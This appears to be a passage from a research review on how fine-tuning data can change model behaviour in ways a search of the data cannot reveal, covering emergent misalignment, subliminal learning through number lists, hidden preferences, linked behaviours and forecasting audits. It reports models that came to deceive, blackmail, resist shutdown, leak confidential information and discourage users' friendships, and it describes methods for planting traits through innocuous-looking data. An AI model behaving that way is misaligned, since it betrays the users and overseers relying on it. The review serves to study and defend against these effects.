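Training on Anthropic's advice chats made blackmail rarer, even though the chats never put the AI itself in a position to blackmail anyone. Other researchers have built datasets that exclude a behaviour and measured how much training on them still changes it. Their results limit what a developer can conclude from finding no examples of a behaviour in the training data.

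Sometimes a search finds no examples of a behaviour only because it looked for the wrong thing. *Tell Me About Yourself* (Betley, Bao and colleagues, 2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on multiple-choice questions about money, such as whether to take $50 for certain or a 50% probability of $100. Every target answer took the gamble, but the data contained no words such as "risk" and "chance". Asked to describe its attitude to risk in one word, the model answered "bold", "aggressive" or "reckless" 97% of the time. A keyword search for "risk" would have found nothing in this dataset, although every response showed the behaviour. The written definition and judge described earlier should catch a case like this, but they help less when the behaviour really is missing.

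### Bad code and bad advice

*Emergent misalignment* is broad misbehaviour that follows fine-tuning on a narrow kind of bad example. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (2026) describes the original experiment, in which researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o only on insecure code and it then gave harmful responses to prompts unrelated to programming. Insecure code works but leaves the user open to attack. For instance, a function that copies a file might also let anyone alter the copy.

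*Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) repeated the experiment on GPT-4o, and misbehaviour rose on all six tests, including by 23.1 percentage points on deception and 13.4 on the paper's own alignment benchmark. The effect is less consistent in other models. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) cites a replication attempt that found it consistently in only 2 of 12 open-weight models, mostly the largest.

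A developer who searched the insecure code dataset for harmful advice would find none, and no requests for advice either, so the training loss doesn't determine how the model will respond to such requests. One common explanation for the harmful responses is that the model learned during pretraining about characters who misbehave in many ways, and that training on one kind of misbehaviour makes it more likely to act like those characters in general. If that is right, the developer needs to count responses that work against the user, rather than only harmful advice. A judge would find these easily, because every response in the dataset works against the user.

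The choice of test questions can inflate the reported rates. Many studies reuse the same eight open-ended questions, one of which asks how to make a quick buck. *Large Language Models Generate Harmful Responses Using a Distinct Mechanism* (2026) points out that a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice will probably answer that question with risky financial advice, as it was trained to do. The paper therefore counts a response only if it is misaligned, coherent and outside the subject of the training data.

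An average over eight questions doesn't show how the bad answers are spread among them. A model that always answers one question badly and never the others has a rate of 12.5%, the same as a model that answers each question badly an eighth of the time. Sampling each question 50 times gives a precise rate for those eight questions but is little evidence of the rate on others. If the researchers picked the questions because earlier models had answered them badly, the rate will tend to be higher than on a fresh set.

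This objection casts more doubt on the size of the effect than on its existence, because a single question far from the training data can show that the behaviour has spread. A few convenient questions also can't explain increases on six different tests. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* proposes replacing the single rate with separate scores for eight behaviours, measured on 3,202 items and compared with the scores of models fine-tuned on matched harmless data.

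### Preferences carried by lists of numbers

Insecure code is at least visibly bad. In *subliminal learning*, the training data look unrelated to the behaviour. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) follows the original procedure:

1. Give a model, the teacher, an instruction such as "You love cats."
2. Have the teacher continue lists of numbers, and filter out anything that refers to cats.
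3. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the same model, the student, on about 10,000 of these lists, without the instruction.
4. Ask the student questions such as "What is your favorite animal?"

The student names cats more often than before. *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression* (2026) reports that in the original experiments, the filter removed 23–38% of the number data, and traits also passed through code and written reasoning. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) notes that the method worked when teacher and student shared a base model.

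Part of the signal is simply how often the teacher chooses each number. *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining* (2026) recorded how often biased teachers began a list with each number, then built new lists by drawing every number at random with those frequencies. Across four traits and three versions of a small model, these lists kept 40% to 92% of the effect. A developer could in principle detect the signal by counting, but would have to count particular numbers and know that they were linked to cats.

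Ren's formula suggests why this might work. The overlap $\kappa$ between a list of numbers and a question about animals should be close to zero, but thousands of small updates in the same direction can add up. The value of $\kappa$ also depends on the model's parameters, so a list that pushes one model towards cats may have no effect on another.

Long and Paulo (2026), in *Instilling Behavior by Not Training on Specific Random Numbers*, got a similar result without a teacher. They trained models on lists of uniformly random numbers but left selected numbers out of the loss. For example, they could make a model more likely to name the elephant by skipping the numbers they predicted would push it away from elephants. The numbers that worked differed between models, and even between training runs that differed only in random seed or data order. This is a preliminary note, and Long and Paulo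 don't know why the method works. But if the result holds up, nobody could find the cause by reading the data, because the lists are random.

*Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that a trait related to the teacher's can increase more than the teacher's own trait. A developer who tested only for a suspected trait could therefore miss the larger change.

### Trying to predict a preference for Reagan

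Wang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *From Data to Behavior*, asked whether a developer could predict such changes before training. For one dataset, a teacher with instructions to love Ronald Reagan had answered ordinary requests. Asked for a rhyme scheme, for instance, it replied "AAB". People and language models then screened the data for any connection with Reagan. After training on 8,747 of these examples, Qwen3-14B mentioned Reagan in 98.4% of its responses to questions about its favourite leader, up from 9.4%. (The count also takes in the model's reasoning before it answers, so some of these mentions may not be endorsements.)

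Neither a keyword search of the training data nor GPT-4o predicted the change, even though GPT-4o was given an explanation of subliminal learning and told to look for subtle signs such as a folksy, optimistic tone. The screening had already removed most of what either method could find, which makes these failures less surprising.

Wang and colleagues' own method looks at how the model represents the data internally. They run the original model on each training example and record its hidden state, the set of values that represents the text so far, at the last token. At each layer $l$ of the model, they average these states over all $n$ examples:

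$$\bar{h}^{(l)} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} h_i^{(l)}$$

They then ask the original model the test questions and add a multiple of this average to its internal activity at the same layer:

$$\tilde{a}^{(l)} = a^{(l)} + \alpha\,\bar{h}^{(l)}$$

The averaging should cancel much of what is particular to each example and keep what they share. If the examples share a faint association with Reagan, adding the average should make the model mention him more. The procedure changed none of the model's parameters and took about 450 seconds of GPU time, compared with 1,700 to 2,500 for fine-tuning.

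The table gives the percentage of Qwen3-14B's responses that mention each target. "Ordinary data" is a comparison set with no hidden preference, and the paper reports small changes as no change.

| Target | Before | After ordinary data | After biased data | Prediction for biased data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panda | 13.4 | 13.4 | 30.0 | 25.8 |
| The UK | 5.4 | 5.4 | 11.2 | 13.0 |
| Reagan | 9.4 | 9.4 | 98.4 | 22.0 |
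| New York City | 75.8 | 0.8 | 3.4 | 83.0 |

The predictions for pandas and the UK are close. For Reagan, the method got the direction right but predicted a rise of 13 points instead of 89. No strength $\alpha$ would have given a much better prediction, because the model produced nonsense when $\alpha$ reached about 3. The prediction was also too low for a larger model, Qwen2.5-32B, which mentioned pandas in 63.4% of its responses after training, against a predicted 23.2%.

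The method predicted that the model would mention New York City more often after fine-tuning, but the rate fell sharply. Wang and colleagues call this an anomaly and leave it for future work, though the comparison set helps explain it. Ordinary data lowered the rate even further, to 0.8%, so this kind of fine-tuning must have suppressed mentions of New York whether or not the data carried a preference for it. The biased data left the rate 2.6 points higher than ordinary data did. The method may have detected that small difference and missed the much larger general drop.

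The choice of $\alpha$ also makes the predictions look better than they would in practice. Wang and colleagues tried values from 0 to 8 and reported the best result, which they describe as the strongest setting at which the model stayed coherent while showing the most of the behaviour. Selecting $\alpha$ this way favours predicting an increase. A developer who doesn't know what to look for would also have to choose the test questions, and would find no reason in the Reagan data to ask about presidents.

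In a safety experiment, fine-tuning Qwen3-14B on insecure code raised its rate of unsafe responses to 200 attack prompts from 40.75% to 45.4%. Fine-tuning it on secure code raised the rate more, to 47.85%, so the increase after insecure code is not, on its own, good evidence of emergent misalignment, in which training on bad code leads to broad misconduct.

### Good examples that teach the wrong lesson

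*Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* reports misalignment after fine-tuning on acceptable responses with no hidden signal. The responses recommended selecting farm animals by sex, which farmers routinely do. After four small Llama and Qwen models were fine-tuned on 1,000 of these examples, the share of misaligned responses to questions about people, such as fairness at work, rose from 0.6–3.4% to 29.2–51.1%. Fine-tuning on advice to keep and share research data had a similar but smaller effect on questions about users' personal data.

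A judge had removed the few training examples it classed as misaligned, so a count of sexist advice would have been zero. But the data still contained the behaviour the models learned, which was choosing by sex. In the terms used for held-out probes, this is overuse, because the training examples showed the behaviour only where it was right and none showed where it should not be used.

The test made misalignment easy to provoke, because GPT-5.6 Sol wrote each question to match a training example, with similar vocabulary, and another model then made the questions more challenging. When the researchers reworded the questions, misalignment fell but stayed well above its starting level, so the models had learned more than a set of phrases.

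Adding good responses from the tested subject to the privacy data reliably helped, but adding general safety examples didn't, even with up to 4,000 of them, four times the number of original training examples. On the eight standard questions for emergent misalignment, the fine-tuned models misbehaved in at most 2% of responses.

### Behaviours linked by earlier training

The behaviour can also come from an earlier stage of training. In *Behavioral Couplings*, Hahm, Jin and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,000 documents about Ducky, an invented character who explains science like a playful rubber duck and discourages people from having human friends. They trained Qwen3.5-9B and gpt-oss-20B on these documents, mixed with ordinary web text, and then fine-tuned the models on 1,000 responses that explained science in Ducky's style. None of the responses discouraged friendship, but the models began to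 urge users to let their friendships lapse.

Two other invented characters gave similar results. One loves owls and acacia trees, and the other studies quantum mechanics in order to conquer humanity. In each case the researchers fine-tuned on one behaviour and measured its untrained partner:

| Training | Rate of the untrained partner behaviour |
|---|---|
| Documents only | 0% |
| Fine-tuning only | 0% |
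| Documents, then fine-tuning | 23–93% |
| Documents, then fine-tuning on a similar but different behaviour | 0–10% |

The last row (for Qwen only) shows that further fine-tuning wasn't enough unless it taught the model the behaviour that the documents had linked to the partner, such as a love of owls rather than cats. Links could also form a chain. When a second set of documents described a character who discourages friendship and recommends whisky, training on Ducky's style led the model to recommend whisky as well, although no document mentioned both.

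These documents state the links far more bluntly than ordinary text would. The owl documents, for example, had to state that anyone whose favourite animal is not an owl has no favourite tree or prefers a tree other than the acacia. This bluntness probably accounts for some of the selectivity. Each rate also comes from only ten questions, with ten responses to each.

Anthropic took a similar route when it trained models on documents about its constitution before fine-tuning them on chats. Counting examples in the SFT data can't reveal such a link, because the evidence for it is in the earlier documents. If the pretraining text is full of attentive shop assistants who ask about budgets, a model fine-tuned to sound like an attentive shop assistant might start asking about budgets without a single example. Nobody seems to have tested this, but a system prompt is an easy way to look for such links.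 When Hahm and colleagues merely instructed their document-trained models to show the first behaviour, the linked behaviour appeared in 45–56% of responses.

### Datasets designed to surprise their readers

Most of these cases took researchers a lot of work to construct. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026) automated the process in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*. They chose eight behaviours, such as recommending drink-driving, resisting shutdown and speaking as if from the nineteenth century, and searched for ordinary-looking datasets that would produce them.

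In one of their four methods, a language model writes descriptions of possible datasets and then generates about 150 examples from each. The researchers fine-tune the small model Qwen3-1.7B on the examples and measure the behaviour. They keep the most successful descriptions, have the language model make small changes to them, and repeat.

Each behaviour has a list of 7 to 45 banned words and phrases. The list for drink-driving includes "car", "road" and "beer", so the data should not come close to discussing it. Three of the methods remove or reject text containing a banned term. The evolutionary method only tells the writing model to avoid these terms, so some may appear in its data.

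The search produced 9,119 candidate datasets, and 6,575 of them still raised the target behaviour above the original model's rate when a stronger judge checked the results. One consists of everyday questions unrelated to distress, but the model trained on it responds to criticism with repeated apologies. Most of the datasets (72%) also had the intended effect on all five other models tested.

The typical effect is modest. For two of the behaviours, the original model's rate was zero, so three responses with some sign of the behaviour were enough for a dataset to qualify. The stronger judge also read the same responses that had been used to select the dataset, which corrects for the first judge's errors but not for chance in sampling. Ye and colleagues found that some effects disappeared when they retrained the model.

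They then tested whether machine-learning researchers could predict the effects. Twenty-one researchers who had passed an attention check read examples from the datasets and chose the resulting behaviour from the list of eight. The researchers were right 63% of the time. Many datasets produce several behaviours, any of which counted as correct, so guessing at random would have scored 50%. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 86%.

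GPT-5.6 Sol's score is less impressive than it looks, because when the model didn't name the intended behaviour, it usually answered "resisting shutdown", which 67% of the datasets produced. Someone who gave that answer every time, without reading the data, would have beaten the human experts. When only the intended behaviour counted as correct, the model scored 57% and the experts 21%, with chance at 12.5%, so the model evidently detected something in the data that the experts missed.

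### Forecasting behaviour from an audit

Chen, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Forecasting*, tried to turn this kind of reading into a usable forecast. They fine-tuned 17 models on 32 datasets and measured 16 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sycophancy and deception. The forecaster estimates the probability that a given dataset will noticeably increase a given misbehaviour in a given model.

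Frontier models did poorly when simply asked for that probability. The main measure is AUROC, the chance that a forecaster gives a higher probability to a case where misbehaviour increased than to one where it didn't. Guessing scores 0.5, and these models scored between 0.48 and 0.65.

Chen and colleagues' system reached 0.80. It has one model audit the dataset and report patterns that might corrupt behaviour, and another rate how coherently those patterns push towards each misbehaviour. A simple statistical model combines the rating for the misbehaviour in question with three other numbers:

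- the highest rating for any misbehaviour, as a measure of how broadly the data might corrupt the model
- how often this misbehaviour increased in earlier experiments
- how often the target model already showed it

The highest rating was far more useful than the specific one. This fits emergent misalignment, where the general character of the data matters more than its subject.

On a test set with equal numbers of increases and non-increases, the system was right 69.7% of the time, which is better than chance but not good enough to replace testing the trained model. Most of the datasets contain deliberately flawed responses, subtle enough to get past a safety monitor, so the auditor often has something to find. The forecasts may be much worse for lists of numbers. The system also learned from multiple-choice answers, which may not match how a model behaves in conversation.

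The researchers tried the system on 1,000 examples from UltraChat, one of the datasets that Shaikh and colleagues searched for questions. Removing the examples the system flagged reduced misbehaviour on the multiple-choice test for all four models. But when Chen and colleagues audited GPT-4.1 in simulated conversations, the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

### From engineered data to natural transcripts

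Natural transcripts probably have weaker effects. Every example in the Reagan dataset came from a teacher with the same hidden instruction, so they could all shift the model in the same direction. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that prediction would be harder if only some examples were biased. Conversations written by thousands of people for their own purposes should shift the model in many directions, and these shifts should partly cancel out. Ye and colleagues also kept only the datasets that worked, so their collection can't be used to estimate how often an ordinary dataset has a side effect.

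However, the assistant responses in natural transcripts vary less than the user messages. For example, a few OpenAI models wrote all the replies in WildChat, and any faint but consistent trait in one model's writing would be present in all of its responses.

Something like this seems to have happened to Google's Gemini. In *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?*, Engels and Nanda (2026) studied a version that had been through SFT alone and was prone to confusion about the date and, in a contrived test, to blackmail. They trace both largely to the model that wrote the SFT responses. For some small sets of prompts, having a different model write the responses removed the behaviour, but deleting the prompts did not. Luo and colleagues found a similar difference between rewriting examples and deleting them. Engels and Nanda still don't know which features of the data transmit the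 behaviour.

Dixit (2026), in *Filtering Harmful Actions Isn't Enough*, had Gemini 2.5 Flash write about 1,000 records of an agent using tools, some with harmful steps such as slowing down another program. Training Llama 3.3 70B on them raised its rate of leaking confidential information in an agentic test from 4.6% to 24.9%. Training on the same records with the harmful steps removed still raised it to 24.6%. Training on records that Gemini had written as harmless from the start raised it to 15.5%, so more than half of the increase didn't depend on harmful intent. The remaining nine points may come from traces of that intent, or from the gaps left by the deleted steps. Dixit tested leaking with a single prompt, so the figures could change with a different one.

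Ye and colleagues mention that a dataset meant to teach Claude Opus 4.7 business skills also made it less honest, which Anthropic discovered only after deployment. Training data can therefore have side effects even when nobody designed it to, although we don't know how often this happens.

Counting still has some use despite these findings, because in nearly all of the experiments the training data had no occasions for the behaviour either. The number lists contained no questions about animals, and the farming examples contained none about people. As with the computer shop, the loss then does not determine the behaviour, so we cannot predict from a count of zero whether the behaviour will change or in which direction.

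The situation is different when the count covers hundreds of vague laptop requests, all answered directly. Each of those examples trains the model to answer rather than ask a question, and in none of these experiments did a hidden signal overcome that kind of training. A developer can still expect the model to ask less often on similar requests. Besides counting, the developer should record which model or person wrote each response, since changing the writer may fix a problem that deleting examples does not.
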